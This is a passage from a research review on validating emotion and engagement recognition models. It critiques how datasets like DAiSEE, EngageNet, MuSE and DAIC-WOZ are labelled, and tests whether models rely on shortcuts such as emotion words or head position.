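The wrong label is an obvious possible explanation for the failure of the speech models, which learned from observers' ratings. It can't explain the results of Coles and colleagues, whose teams trained models on the viewers' own ratings and still gained little from bodily signals. It may not explain the speech results either. If voices carried no trace of felt arousal, observers could not hear it, and a model trained on speakers' own ratings would fail too. To find out, researchers would have to train two models on the same natural recordings,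 one on observers' ratings and one on speakers' ratings, and test both against the speakers' reports. El-Tawil and colleagues could not do this with MuSE because it has no self-reports for individual segments.

Error in self-reports limits how closely any measure can correlate with them. If the reports have a reliability of 0.5, the correction for attenuation implies that even a perfect measure of felt emotion would correlate with them at no more than √0.5, or 0.71. Researchers could roughly estimate this limit by asking several questions at each moment or repeating a question shortly afterwards. In MuSE, the CCC of 0.8 for valence on the most significant passages makes it hard to dismiss the speakers' valence reports as noise. Neither observers nor any model could predict the speakers' arousal reports, so those reports lack similar support and may simply be poor.

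Missing information is the hardest explanation to establish, because a better model might always extract information that the last one did not. The most convincing test so far is to add information while keeping the labels fixed, as Bagdon and colleagues did with their descriptions of events. It would also be useful to train on increasing numbers of self-reports and see whether accuracy levels off.

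A single study could combine these tests. Suppose that speakers' reports have a reliability of 0.6, which limits a model's correlation with them to about 0.77, and that a model trained on observers' labels reaches 0.3. If training the same model on speakers' reports raises the correlation to 0.5, the observers' labels caused that part of the shortfall. If further recordings then bring no improvement but a description of the speaker's day raises the correlation to 0.65, the description supplied information that the voice lacked. The researchers would also need to test the model on new speakers and on changes within each speaker, because a model trained on self-reports can also learn which kinds of people tend to call themselves calm.

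## Recognising student engagement from video

Engagement can mean several things, so researchers have to choose which construct to measure before they can choose a label. Educational psychologists usually distinguish three kinds. Behavioural engagement means taking part by attending class, staying on task and handing in work. Emotional engagement is a student's attitude to the lesson, such as interest or boredom. Cognitive engagement is the mental effort of understanding the material.

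A student can score high on one kind of engagement and low on another. *The Faces of Engagement* (Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of students who do their assigned work well but are bored by it, and so have high behavioural but low emotional engagement. A student who looks out of the window while working through a proof in her head is cognitively engaged, but an observer would probably mark her as off task. A camera records behaviour directly, but it gives only partial evidence of emotion and, at best, indirect evidence of thought.

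### Rating how engaged a student appears

Whitehill and colleagues carried out one of the first thorough studies of engagement recognition from video. They filmed 34 undergraduates playing iPad games that trained memory and reasoning. Each student took a three-minute test, trained for 35 minutes and then took the test again. A team of students then rated silent clips and still frames from the recordings on a scale from 1 (not engaged at all) to 4 (very engaged).

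The team told labellers to rate how engaged a student appeared to be, because asking what was really going on in the student's mind had made the task too open-ended. A frame that caught a student mid-blink therefore got a 1, as did a frame of a student looking at the experimenter. Averaging over many frames nearly removes the effect of a single blink, but it doesn't solve every such problem. For example, one student turned his head for several seconds to listen to the experimenter. The labeller rated him as not engaged when viewing the frames separately, but as highly engaged after viewing the whole clip.

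Labellers rating still frames on all four levels agreed with a kappa of 0.56. Their kappa for telling level 1 from level 4 was 0.96, a figure featured prominently in the paper's abstract. That comparison leaves out the two middle levels, which made up 56% of the images. The team had also discarded every image on which two labellers differed by more than one level. This removed 28% of the images, including any that one person had rated 1 and another 4, so agreement on the rest was bound to be high.

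The software's ratings correlated at 0.50 with the labellers' average for students it had not seen, compared with 0.71 for an individual labeller. For eight students at a second university, the software's correlation fell to 0.36.

### Test scores and learning gains

Whitehill and colleagues report that engagement labels predicted students' final test scores about as well as their initial test scores did (correlations of 0.47 and 0.44). The 0.47 is based on 21 students, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75. It was also calculated from the share of frames rated 4. The average rating had a correlation of 0.37 with final scores, which was not statistically significant.

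The share of frames rated 4 correlated even more strongly, at 0.57, with students' scores on the test they took before the training. Engagement during the training cannot have caused those earlier scores, but students who were already good at the game may have looked more engaged while they played. After the team controlled for the initial test scores, the correlation with the final test fell to 0.29 and was no longer significant.

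Neither the human nor the automatic labels correlated significantly with learning gains, the improvement from the first test to the second. Whitehill and colleagues suggest that this is because the best students had little room to improve and nearly everyone is engaged in a short laboratory session. They searched for a rescaling of the scores that would reveal a link and found one with a correlation of 0.44, but warned readers not to rely on it because they had tried so many. Their explanations are reasonable, and 21 students are too few to rule out a real link, but the study provides no good evidence that students who looked more engaged learned more.

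### Is perceived engagement a legitimate target?

Whitehill and colleagues set out to measure perceived engagement, meaning engagement as an outside observer judges it. Teachers constantly act on such judgements, for instance by slowing down when a class looks lost, so automating them could help a teacher who can't see every student in an online course. If perceived engagement is the construct, an observer's rating measures it directly and is not a proxy label, which gives the researchers a defence against the charge of measuring the wrong thing.

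This defence supports a modest interpretation, such as a display labelled "looks engaged to observers", but not a report to parents that their daughter was disengaged on Tuesday. It also assumes that the labellers judge engagement as a teacher would. They were students of computer science, cognitive science and psychology, and they worked from silent clips or isolated frames. A pupil caught mid-blink in a single frame may look disengaged, but a teacher who saw him blink would not think he had tuned out. Labels meant to automate teachers' perceptions should come from teachers who know what was happening in the lesson.

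Whitehill and colleagues criticise older checklists for counting behaviours such as "sitting quietly", which they regard as signs of compliance more than engagement. A label that depends on whether a student looks at the screen is open to the same objection.

### Thirty datasets and seven choices

*Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement in Virtual Learning* (Khan, Abedi and Colella, 2022) reviews 30 datasets for recognising engagement in online learning and compares them on seven dimensions of annotation.

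| Dimension | Decision | Choices in the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who gives the labels | Experts, untrained students, crowd workers or the learners themselves |
| Data modality | What labellers see or hear | Video, still images, audio, screen recordings or mouse movements |
| Timing | When they label | During the session or afterwards |
| Temporal resolution | How much time one label covers | From a single frame to a whole session |
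| Level of abstraction | Whether to label engagement as a whole or by kind | Usually as a whole |
| Combination | How to merge separate kinds into one label | A fixed rule, or no merging |
| Quantification | How to express the result | Two to six levels, unordered categories or a continuous score |

These choices can give the same student very different labels. Suppose a bored student keeps working through her exercises while thinking about the weekend. Some datasets record only whether students are on task, so she would get their best label. Another reserves its higher levels for students who also show emotional engagement, so she would rank lower. A third treats mind-wandering as disengagement. A model trained on on-task labels and tested on the third dataset would seem to fail even if it had learned its training labels perfectly.

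Different products may need to measure different constructs, but it is a problem when researchers call all of these constructs "engagement" and compare accuracy figures across them. In their review, Khan and colleagues found that very few of the datasets used a scale that psychologists had validated. For one dataset, the observers received no guidance on what engagement meant. They recommend collecting both observer labels and self-reports.

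### How DAiSEE got its labels

For *DAiSEE* (2016), Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues filmed 112 students in places such as dormitories, laboratories and libraries while they watched one educational and one recreational video. Following Whitehill and colleagues, they cut the recordings into ten-second clips and used four levels of engagement, from very low to very high. They left out a neutral option because people had tended to choose it when unsure.

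Ten crowd workers rated each of 12,583 clips for engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration. Two teams of three psychologists also labelled 1,157 of the clips by consensus. Gupta and colleagues removed every worker whose weighted kappa with the psychologists was below 0.5, which left a median of four annotations per clip. They then dropped clips with fewer than four, leaving 9,068, and combined the remaining annotations with the Dawid-Skene method.

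The workers' combined labels matched the psychologists' labels for 70% of the clips that both groups had labelled. This test was favourable because the team had kept only workers who agreed reasonably well with the psychologists on those same clips. Gupta and colleagues do not break the figure down by emotional state. If agreement was also 70% for engagement, and the psychologists used the four levels in the same proportions as the final labels, chance would produce 45% agreement and the kappa would be about 0.46.

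In another check, ten people watched 100 clips and said whether they agreed with each label. A majority agreed for 84 clips, and most disputes over the rest were about intensity. But it is easier to agree with a label someone else has chosen than to choose the same one independently.

Khan and colleagues list several later complaints about DAiSEE. Two research teams published examples in which they considered the labels on clips of the same student wrong or inconsistent, and one of the teams argued that engagement needs a continuous scale. Abedi and Khan, two of the review's three authors, had themselves complained that the labels mislead models in training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) add in *CMOSE* that many models have struggled to distinguish DAiSEE's disengaged, engaged and highly engaged students.

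Wu and colleagues introduced a rival dataset of 12,193 clips from online presentation classes. Experienced teachers listed behaviours, such as looking down and active head movements, and assigned each a level of engagement. Seven labellers applied the list and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical ratings) of 0.84. As in the Vietnamese classrooms, this agreement is evidence only of reliability. A student who looks down may be disengaged or may be taking notes.

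### What a constant guess can score

Of DAiSEE's 9,068 clips, 61 are labelled "very low" for engagement, 459 "low", 4,477 "high" and 4,071 "very high". A program that ignored the video and always answered "high" would be right 49.4% of the time. The table compares guesses of this kind with the best of the video models that Gupta and colleagues tested. The accuracy of the guesses is calculated on the whole dataset, so it could differ slightly on the test clips.

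| What is predicted | Always giving the commonest label | Best video model |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, four levels | 49.4% | 57.9% |
| Engagement, two levels | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| Boredom, four levels | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Confusion, four levels | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| Frustration, four levels | 77.0% | 79.1% |

Gupta and colleagues took the 94.6% accuracy as a sign that it is much easier to tell whether someone is engaged than how engaged they are. But a program that called every student engaged would be almost as accurate, and it would miss all the disengaged students, whom a teacher might want to find. Average recall shows this failure, because always guessing the same level scores only 50% with two levels and 25% with four.

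Students in front of a camera mostly look at the screen, and the imbalance in DAiSEE is common in other datasets too. Khan and colleagues found it in almost all the datasets they reviewed, and 69% of the clips in CMOSE are labelled "engaged".

Some papers count a prediction as correct if it falls within one level of the label. On DAiSEE, a model that always answered "high" would then be correct for 99% of clips.

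### Relabelling EngageNet

In *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025), ten people with experience in affective computing relabelled 50 clips from EngageNet, a dataset originally labelled by three experts. They followed the dataset's guidelines. Their labels matched the originals 46% of the time and were within one level 89% of the time. Even random guessing would come within one level 62.5% of the time if the four engagement levels were equally common.

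TCCT-Net, a neural network trained on EngageNet, matched 69% of the labels on the full validation set. The 50 clips may have been unusually hard, but the network seems to reproduce the experts' labels better than experienced people can. It had been trained on thousands of examples of where these experts drew the line between "Engaged" and "Highly Engaged", while the ten people had only the written guidelines, so its higher agreement need not mean that it recognises engagement better.

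The researchers also tried to find out which labels were trustworthy. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, answered 15 yes/no questions about each student's visible behaviour and then chose a level of engagement. The researchers treated its agreement with the original label as a sign that the label was reliable. TCCT-Net was far more accurate on the clips where the model agreed with the label (82%) than on the others (58%), but the ten people did slightly worse on those clips (42%) than on the others (50.5%). TCCT-Net may have done better on them because it relies on the same cues as the vision-language model.

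### Asking students about their engagement

Two recent projects asked learners about their own engagement but relied mainly on worn sensors rather than video. In *EduGage* (Leng, Eyal and colleagues, 2026), 16 students each watched four lecture videos of about ten minutes. They wore sensors that recorded brain activity, heart activity, skin conductance and movement, while a webcam tracked their gaze and head position.

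In the study by Leng and colleagues, the video paused about once a minute and the screen showed the words "Report engagement now". The students had learned beforehand to respond by rating how difficult it had been to pay attention during the last minute, from 1 (effortless) to 5 (a heavy struggle). Leng and colleagues acknowledge that this difficulty is only one aspect of engagement and not simply its opposite. A student working through a hard derivation might be fully engaged and still answer 4. Students might also take the on-screen wording literally and reverse the scale by giving a high number for high engagement.

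Of the 699 answers, 434 were 1 or 2 and only 128 were 4 or 5. On new students, the team's main model came within one point of the answer 83.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% for always predicting 2. The model had a clearer advantage when it only had to separate answers of 1 or 2 from higher ones, getting 71% right compared with 62% for always choosing the lower group. Repeating a student's last answer predicted their answer one minute ahead with a smaller average error (0.62 points) than a model using the sensors (0.76).

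In *E3Sense* (Anupkrishnan, Sayar and colleagues, 2026), 30 participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a headband that measured brain activity. Half also wore skin-conductance electrodes on the forehead, and the other half wore them on the wrist. Each person watched three educational videos of about 12 minutes and, after each one, rated their engagement during five segments of it.

The team also counted predictions within one level as correct, but calculated the score separately for each of the five ratings and averaged the results so that common ratings could not dominate. On new people, the best model scored 75.0%, compared with 63.0% for always predicting the most common rating. Without the averaging, always answering "engaged" would have scored 75.6% on the same test segments.

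Eighteen participants also explained what engagement meant to them. Seven gave cognitive criteria, five behavioural and eight emotional, with some overlap. When the team gave a model this information, its score rose from 64.6% to 71.5%. The result is exploratory and the group was small, but it is consistent with one person rating how well they understood a video while another rates how much they enjoyed it. Self-reports therefore don't remove the problem of definition that Khan and colleagues found across datasets, since two students in the same study can define engagement differently.

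### Eight videos and their quizzes

Leng and colleagues checked their ratings against learning. Students took a short quiz before and after two of their four videos, and the team calculated what fraction of the possible improvement each student made. A student who went from 1 to 3 out of 5, for example, gained two of the four available points and scored 0.5. Across the eight videos in the study, average difficulty in paying attention correlated at −0.75 with average learning gain.

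Students learned less from the videos they found hard to attend to, which is some evidence that the ratings are meaningful. But with only eight videos, the true correlation could be between about −0.10 and −0.95. Each student took quizzes on only two videos, so the average gain for each video is based on about four students.

The correlation also compares videos, not students, so it can't show whether students who struggled to pay attention learned less than others who watched the same video. They could even have learned more, if they were also the ones trying hardest. Nor does the correlation show that poor attention reduced learning, because a lecture full of unfamiliar equations could be both hard to attend to and hard to learn from. Leng and colleagues likewise say that the analysis does not validate the ratings for individuals or establish a cause. Because the correlation uses the students'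 own answers, it provides no evidence that the model's predictions are related to learning.

### Gaze, head position and stillness

Video models trained on observers' labels most plausibly learn where a student's head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyes are open. In one of Whitehill and colleagues' models, a head tilted to one side was the strongest sign against the top engagement level, and closed eyes and a head tipped up or down also counted against it. A raised upper lip counted in favour, but the team suspected this was an error caused by students resting a hand on their mouth.

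On EngageNet, TCCT-Net reached its 69% using only the position and rotation of the head. Gaze alone gave 64% and facial movements alone 66%, and no pair of the three inputs did better than head position alone. For a student at a computer, head position mostly shows whether they are facing the screen. Someone who has faced away for several minutes has probably stopped following an online lecture, but facing the screen is much weaker evidence of engagement.

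High engagement is harder to recognise in students who sit still. EngageNet's experts often gave the top label to students who watched quietly with a steady gaze, but a version of TCCT-Net that used the vision-language model's judgements in training tended to rate these students one level lower. It recognised high engagement more reliably in animated people, so a teacher who used it could end up favouring students who nod a lot.

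Cues that predict observers' labels may be less useful for predicting students' own ratings. The same paper tested TCCT-Net on DREAMS, a dataset in which 32 people rated their own engagement every 40 seconds. Its F1 was 0.19 with head position alone and 0.36 with gaze alone. A revised training procedure raised these scores to 0.41 and 0.42, so the original procedure caused much of the initial failure, but head position still had no advantage over gaze. In EduGage, Leng and colleagues tested every combination of their 11 sensor streams. At each size from one to six streams, the best combination left out the webcam's record of gaze and head position. The study had only 16 students, however, so chance partly determined which combination scored best.

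### Visible attention in a real seminar

The most useful evidence on whether visible engagement is related to learning comes from three statistics seminars at a German university. Trained raters watched recordings of 52 students and used a joystick to rate each student's behaviour every second, from −2 (disrupting others) to 2 (for example, asking questions or explaining the material to a neighbour). The researchers then compared each student's average rating for the session with their score on a knowledge test and their own report of how involved, interested and mentally engaged they had been.

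The raters' averages correlated with the three self-reports at 0.49 to 0.62, which is good convergent evidence because the raters did not know what the students had reported. The agreement is much stronger than in Crystal Island, where detectors trained on observers' labels hardly correlated from clip to clip with those trained on students' labels, probably in part because averaging over a whole session removes much of the moment-to-moment error. The ratings also predicted scores on the knowledge test (correlations of 0.30 to 0.42), even after the researchers controlled for students' ability and prior interest.

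The researchers then trained software to reproduce the ratings from head position, gaze and facial movements. They could do this for only 30 students, because laptops, water bottles and other people hid too many faces. The best version also used how similarly neighbouring students behaved. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with self-reported involvement and at 0.39 with self-reported mental engagement, but at only 0.08 with the knowledge test.

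The human raters may have noticed behaviour that the software could not detect, such as a student asking a question about the material. If so, a detector limited to heads and faces would miss much of what made the human ratings informative about learning. But 30 students are too few to be sure, because the true correlation between the software's scores and the knowledge test could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. Narrowing that range to 0.14 on either side of the estimate would take around 200 students.

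## Tests that show what an affect model has learned

The seminar software's scores correlated only weakly with the knowledge test, which suggests that they missed something but doesn't show what the software was responding to. Researchers can find out by changing a model's inputs, restricting its training data, or comparing its scores with well-chosen other measures. For each test, they need to state what they take the score to mean, because the same result can rule out one interpretation without undermining another.

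| Test | What varies | Result that counts against the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Change one cue | One feature of the input, with the rest held constant | The score follows a cue that should not matter, or ignores one that should |
| Remove the obvious cue | Whether the input contains it | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Train on the suspect cue alone | What the model receives in training | The suspect cue is enough to match the full model |
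| Compare with other measures | The measure that the score is correlated with | The score tracks something else as well as it tracks the construct |
| Compare groups | The group, among people equal on the construct | Average scores differ |

### Changing the words in a flat voice

Speech models predict observers' ratings of valence much better than they used to. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) asked in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* whether one of the best models of the time got valence from the voice or from the words. The model had learned general patterns of speech from 63,000 hours of audio before the team trained it on observers' ratings in MSP-Podcast. The team transcribed the podcast clips automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud without any intended emotion, so any accuracy that remained had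 to come from the words.

On the original recordings, the model's CCC was 0.75 for arousal and 0.63 for valence. On the flat versions, it was 0.04 for arousal but 0.39 for valence. The model evidently predicted arousal from the voice and relied on the words for a good part of its valence predictions. The size of that part is hard to determine because the automatic transcripts contained about one error for every three words, and accurate transcripts might have preserved more of the valence score.

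The team also tested a version in which emotion training had adjusted only a small output layer. Its CCC for valence was 0.59 on the original recordings and 0.02 on the flat ones. The full model had therefore learned to use the words during emotion training, presumably because they helped predict the raters' labels.

The team then synthesised simple sentences that differed in one word. Changing the word barely affected predicted arousal, but the average predicted valence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 for sentences like "That was a dreadful flight", 0.57 with a neutral adjective such as "commercial", and 0.69 with a positive one such as "excellent".

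The model had also apparently learned to treat "not" as a sign of lower valence, regardless of the word it negates. Adding "not" to a sentence with "dreadful" should make it more positive, but the average prediction for such sentences fell from 0.40 to 0.37. For neutral sentences it fell from 0.57 to 0.45, the only one of these changes that was statistically significant. In the training data, clips with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings (a correlation of −0.14).

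### When words are a legitimate cue

A model that estimates how a speaker feels should use the speaker's words. "My father died this morning" is excellent evidence, and a model that ignored it would underrepresent the construct. But relying on words is a fault in a product that claims to measure tone of voice. Suppose a call centre uses such a product to check whether its staff sound friendly. Two employees read from scripts equally warmly, one giving a cancellation notice and the other confirming a refund. If the employee reading the cancellation scores lower, the wording has added construct-irrelevant variance.

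A model can also use a legitimate cue badly. Someone who says "no, not at all, no problem" is being pleasant, but a model that lowers its valence score for each negation could rate the speaker as displeased. Evidence that a model uses words, and that words are relevant, therefore does not establish that it uses them correctly.

Ordinary test data seldom show any of this, because people mostly say sad things in sad voices. Test cases are informative when the words and the voice convey different emotions.

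### Happy words in an angry voice

In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) tested four audio language models, which accept sound as input and answer questions about it in text. They had three speech synthesisers read 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, and told the models to name the emotion from the tone and ignore the meaning of the words.

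Each sentence occurs once in each tone, so a model that did not use the voice would match the tone 25% of the time. For sentences that named an emotion, such as "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", the four models matched the tone in 25% to 29% of clips and the words in 80% to 100%. The tone was not always clear to human listeners, who recognised it in 39% to 62% of clips, depending on the synthesiser, compared with 71% of real recordings. But a conventional emotion model that relied on sound matched the tone about half the time for the same sentences, so the clips contained usable information about tone.

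Real voices produce a similar pattern. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, collected recordings of neutral sentences spoken with various emotions. Given only the audio, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right emotion 34.9% of the time, against 16.9% for always choosing the most common one. This score is better than it looks, because some of the clips came from CREMA-D, where human listeners scored only about 41%. Gemini did worse on laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, scoring 15.7% when always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 32.6%.

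In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) looked for existing conflicts between words and voice in three collections of acted, conversational and spontaneous speech, rather than creating them. They placed the words and the voice of each utterance on the same scales of valence, arousal and dominance (how in control someone seems), then calculated a mismatch score from the distance between the two. The score correlated at 0.65 with people's judgements of mismatch. In all three collections, a larger mismatch raised the odds of an error whenever the language model was given the audio.

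On the acted speech, small classifiers trained on the same measurements of words and voice did no worse on mismatched clips, and possibly did better. If those clips had worse labels, the small classifiers should have done worse on them too.

Models also rely more on words than on tone in other tasks, and the pattern is not limited to one model. *CLASH* (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, detected sarcasm better in speech that kept the words but lost the melody than in speech that kept only the melody, with an AUC about 0.14 higher. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) found that conventional speech emotion models are also vulnerable to conflicts between tone and words, although its test set has only 378 clips.

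Labelling vocal tone and literal meaning separately may help models tell them apart. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) made synthetic clips with one label for the emotion in the voice and another for the sentiment of the words. On clips with positive words in an angry voice, the best of four models got both labels right 44% of the time, and the worst never did. Further training on clips with both labels substantially improved the models that received it. Most emotion datasets give each clip a single label, so training on them does not require a model to distinguish tone from meaning.

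### Tone that never reaches the answer

An audio model might ignore tone because it loses the information early on, or because it keeps it but fails to use it. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, whispered and laughing. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. The classifiers identified the style for new speakers with 82% to 85% accuracy.

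The models' own descriptions of the tone were much less accurate. Qwen2-Audio was right 20% of the time and Chroma-4B 23%, compared with 14% for guessing. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing.

Qwen2.5-Omni is a counterexample. It was right 54% of the time and gave the same answer in every style for fewer than 1% of sentences. It shares most of its design with Qwen2-Audio but was also trained to produce speech, which Koduru and colleagues think explains the difference. Its advantage was greatest for styles that sound very unlike normal speech. It recognised 94% of whispers but only 30% of sad clips, so the results don't show that it recognises sadness well.

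Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found the same gap between activations and answers, including in Qwen2.5-Omni. In eight of 11 combinations of model and task, the tone could be decoded from the language model's late layers. In seven of those eight, the answers reflected only part of that information or none of it. Editing the activations shifted the answers in the intended direction, so the signal can affect them. But the edits mostly made one category more likely for all clips and did not restore the correct answers for individual clips.

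A developer who wants to defend a product has to test its output. Even if the developer finds the right information inside the model, the product's score may not depend on it.

### Taking out the emotion words

Text models have an even more obvious shortcut, which is to detect emotion words. Several studies have found that the activations of language models distinguish between emotions, but they used texts with phrases like "I was devastated", so their classifiers may have detected only words like "devastated".

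*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) uses 96 vignettes that convey eight emotions through situations alone. In one, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photograph and a small urn stand across from the woman's seat. If earlier classifiers only detected emotion words, a classifier working from these texts should perform at chance.

In all six models that Keeman tested, classifiers trained on the activations separated the emotional vignettes from neutral ones almost perfectly. They also distinguished the eight emotions with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with about 1.00 for texts containing emotion words. AUC was 5% to 7% lower in the smallest models, with about a billion parameters, and 1% to 2% lower in those with eight or nine billion. To check whether the classifiers were just responding to vivid writing, Keeman also ran them on 24 equally detailed but unemotional stories,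 and they classed all 24 as neutral.

The word "urn" still signals grief almost as reliably as the word "grief" does. Keeman addressed this by spreading each emotion over three topics, so that grief also appears in stories about a ruined career and the end of a relationship. The strictest version of the test would train a classifier on two of each emotion's topics and test it on the third. Otherwise, the classifier can score well partly by learning which topics go with which emotion.

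The result is good evidence that language models do more than look up emotion words. It provides little evidence about whether they can measure anyone's feelings, because the labels are the emotions Keeman meant to convey, and the vignettes don't describe real people whose own reports could contradict those labels.

### A diagnosis from the interviewer's questions

DAIC-WOZ is a widely used collection of 189 interviews for detecting depression. Its labels come from a questionnaire on which participants rated their own symptoms. A person in another room controlled the interviewer, an animated character named Ellie, by choosing from 191 set prompts. Several teams reported better results when their models also read Ellie's side of the conversation, and they attributed the improvement to the extra context.

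Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on Ellie's prompts alone. A model that detects depression from how people talk should do little better than chance without the participant's words. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over depressed and non-depressed participants, on 35 interviews not used in training.

| Model | Participant's words only | Ellie's prompts only |
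|---|---|---|
| Longformer, a language model for long documents | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network, which relies on individual words | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The graph network relied on a few questions, mostly in the second half of the interview, such as "do you still go to therapy now". The interviewer asked these follow-ups when a participant had mentioned a past diagnosis or treatment, so the model was indirectly using the participant's medical history.

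That history is evidence about depression, so the shortcut can produce accurate predictions. But an interviewer who has just asked about therapy already knows the answer and learns nothing from the software. The prediction would also fail if the interviewer asked everyone or no one about therapy.

With only 12 depressed people among the 35, a few cases could change these scores a lot. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three collections in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*. On Italian interviews, a Longformer trained on the interviewer's words scored 0.98, and one trained on the participants' words scored 0.79. On the 47 official test interviews of DAIC-WOZ, however, the interviewer-only Longformer scored 0.53 and the participant-only version 0.68. The corresponding graph networks scored 0.62 and 0.59. Ellie's prompts clearly contain a shortcut, but it is less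 dependable than it appeared from the first results.

If a model can predict the labels from the suspect cue alone, the cue is predictive, but a model given all the inputs may not use it. The engagement network that scored 69% from head position alone therefore doesn't show that a network given more information relies on head position. Similarly, a depression model given both sides of an interview may or may not use the interviewer's questions. To find out, researchers would have to keep the participant's answers, swap the interviewer's questions, and see whether the full model's prediction changes.

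### Self-reports and personality

Changing cues can show which ones affect a score, but not whether the score tracks what people feel. To test that, researchers need a separate measure of the feelings, and preferably a measure of something else for contrast. *Evaluating the Validity of Automated Emotion Detection from Spontaneous Expressions across Modalities* describes a study that had both and produced the Personality-Emotion Mapping (PEM) dataset. The researchers recorded 114 people who watched emotionally provocative film clips, and applied one open-source tool to their faces, another to their words and a third to their voices.

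The researchers correlated the tools' scores with what participants said they had felt and with the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and neuroticism. A happiness score should correlate with reported happiness. If it correlated just as strongly with extraversion, the tool might only be detecting who has an expressive face. The two comparisons are not fully separate, because some traits should be related to some emotions, and the study used expected negative relationships as convergent evidence.

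The evidence for validity was limited for the face and text tools and poor for the audio tool. The researchers concluded that existing models cannot yet accurately measure basic emotions in real life, but testing three tools is not enough to establish this for existing models in general. The text tool, for example, only matched words against a list.

Personality comparisons are also limited because a trait has one value per person, so these correlations compare different people, whose resting faces differ. The correlations with self-reports are worth calculating within each person as well.

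### Equal feelings, equal scores

A score can be valid for most people and wrong for some. Measurement invariance means that people who are equal on the construct get the same expected score, whatever group they belong to. In a simple model,

score = *a* + *b* × engagement + error,

where *a* sets the level of the scores and *b* sets how strongly they respond to engagement. Invariance requires both to be the same in every group. If *a* is lower for one group, its members lose the same number of points at every level of engagement. If *b* is lower, the scores of the most engaged students in that group suffer most. The model trained on American faces that failed in Japan until Cowen and colleagues rescaled the facial measures probably had problems of this kind.

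A test of invariance has to compare people from different groups who are equal on some other measure of the construct, such as self-report. Comparing the groups' average scores doesn't test invariance, because the groups may really differ. Comparing accuracy against observers' labels doesn't test it either, because the labels may share the software's bias.

Noise in that other measure can make fair software look biased. Suppose true engagement is one unit lower in afternoon classes than in morning classes, the software is fair with *b* = 1, and self-reports have a reliability of 0.7 within each class. Among students who give the same answer, those in the afternoon will still be 0.3 units less engaged on average, because matching on noisy answers removes only 70% of the true difference. Their scores will also be 0.3 lower on average, so the software will look biased against them. An auditor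 can correct for this with an estimate of the reliability, but must ask students the same question more than once, or ask several questions, to get one.

People tend to recognise faces of their own race more easily than others, which psychologists call the cross-race effect. In *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) audited software that reads facial expressions and found a similar effect. They point out that these programs generalise from the examples they have learned from, so validation on one population is weak support for using them on another.

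An audit that uses photographs labelled by expression can test only whether software gives equal scores to equal expressions. If people in one group show less anger on their faces than equally angry people in other groups, the software could pass that audit and still underrate that group's anger.

Invariance is easier to check in a psychological test with many questions, because a person's performance on the whole test can be used to judge whether any one question is unfair. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)*, which measures how well people recognise emotions in others, compared groups question by question and found mostly small differences by race and gender, and no large ones. An engagement score has no such internal standard, so the audit depends on imperfect outside measures.

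### Seven criteria and GoEmotions

Few datasets come with all of this evidence. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 influential language-processing papers that propose measures of social constructs such as ideology, hate and emotion, and rated each paper "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven criteria. One of the 17 introduced GoEmotions, the collection of Reddit comments labelled by outside raters.

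| Criterion | What a "yes" requires | GoEmotions | "Yes" among 17 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A definition from established theory, independent of the dataset | Partial | 10 |
| Content | A formal review by experts or a structured pilot | Partial | 6 |
| Reliability | Agreement or stability, corrected for chance | Yes | 11 |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with an independent, established measure | Partial | 1 |
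| Discriminant validity | Tests that rule out nuisances such as topic, style and length | No | 0 |
| Predictive validity | Prediction of a real outcome outside the dataset | No | 1 |
| Confounding | A causal method that separates the construct from nuisances | Partial | 0 |

Reliability was the criterion most papers met, but it reveals the least about what a label means. GoEmotions did not meet the criterion of predicting a real-world outcome. This matters little unless someone uses its labels to make claims about the writers, because a dataset of perceived emotion in comments has no obvious outcome to predict. Its lack of discriminant tests matters for any use, because a model trained on it could learn topic instead of emotion.

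*The Proxy Presumption* also tries two of its tests on one GoEmotions label, gratitude. The gratitude score was fairly stable when the researchers changed the language model or the formatting of the text. Length and punctuation explained only 2% of the score's variance, but features meant to capture topic explained 78%. The paper takes this as a sign that the score can largely be predicted from something it isn't meant to measure.

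The topic, length and punctuation features together predicted the raters' gratitude labels with an AUC of 0.97. But the topic features were built from the words in each comment, and "thanks" should not be treated as a nuisance in a measure of gratitude. The highest-scoring comments included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!" One of the errors, a sarcastic comment that opens with "Yeah thank you" and continues with an insult, is more informative. A set of sarcastic thanks and grateful comments that never use the word would better test whether the score measures gratitude.

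*The Proxy Presumption* recommends that future audits use independent raters and report their agreement. But it gives no agreement figure for its own ratings of the 17 papers, so it would not itself be rated "yes" for reliability.

### A validation plan for a webcam score

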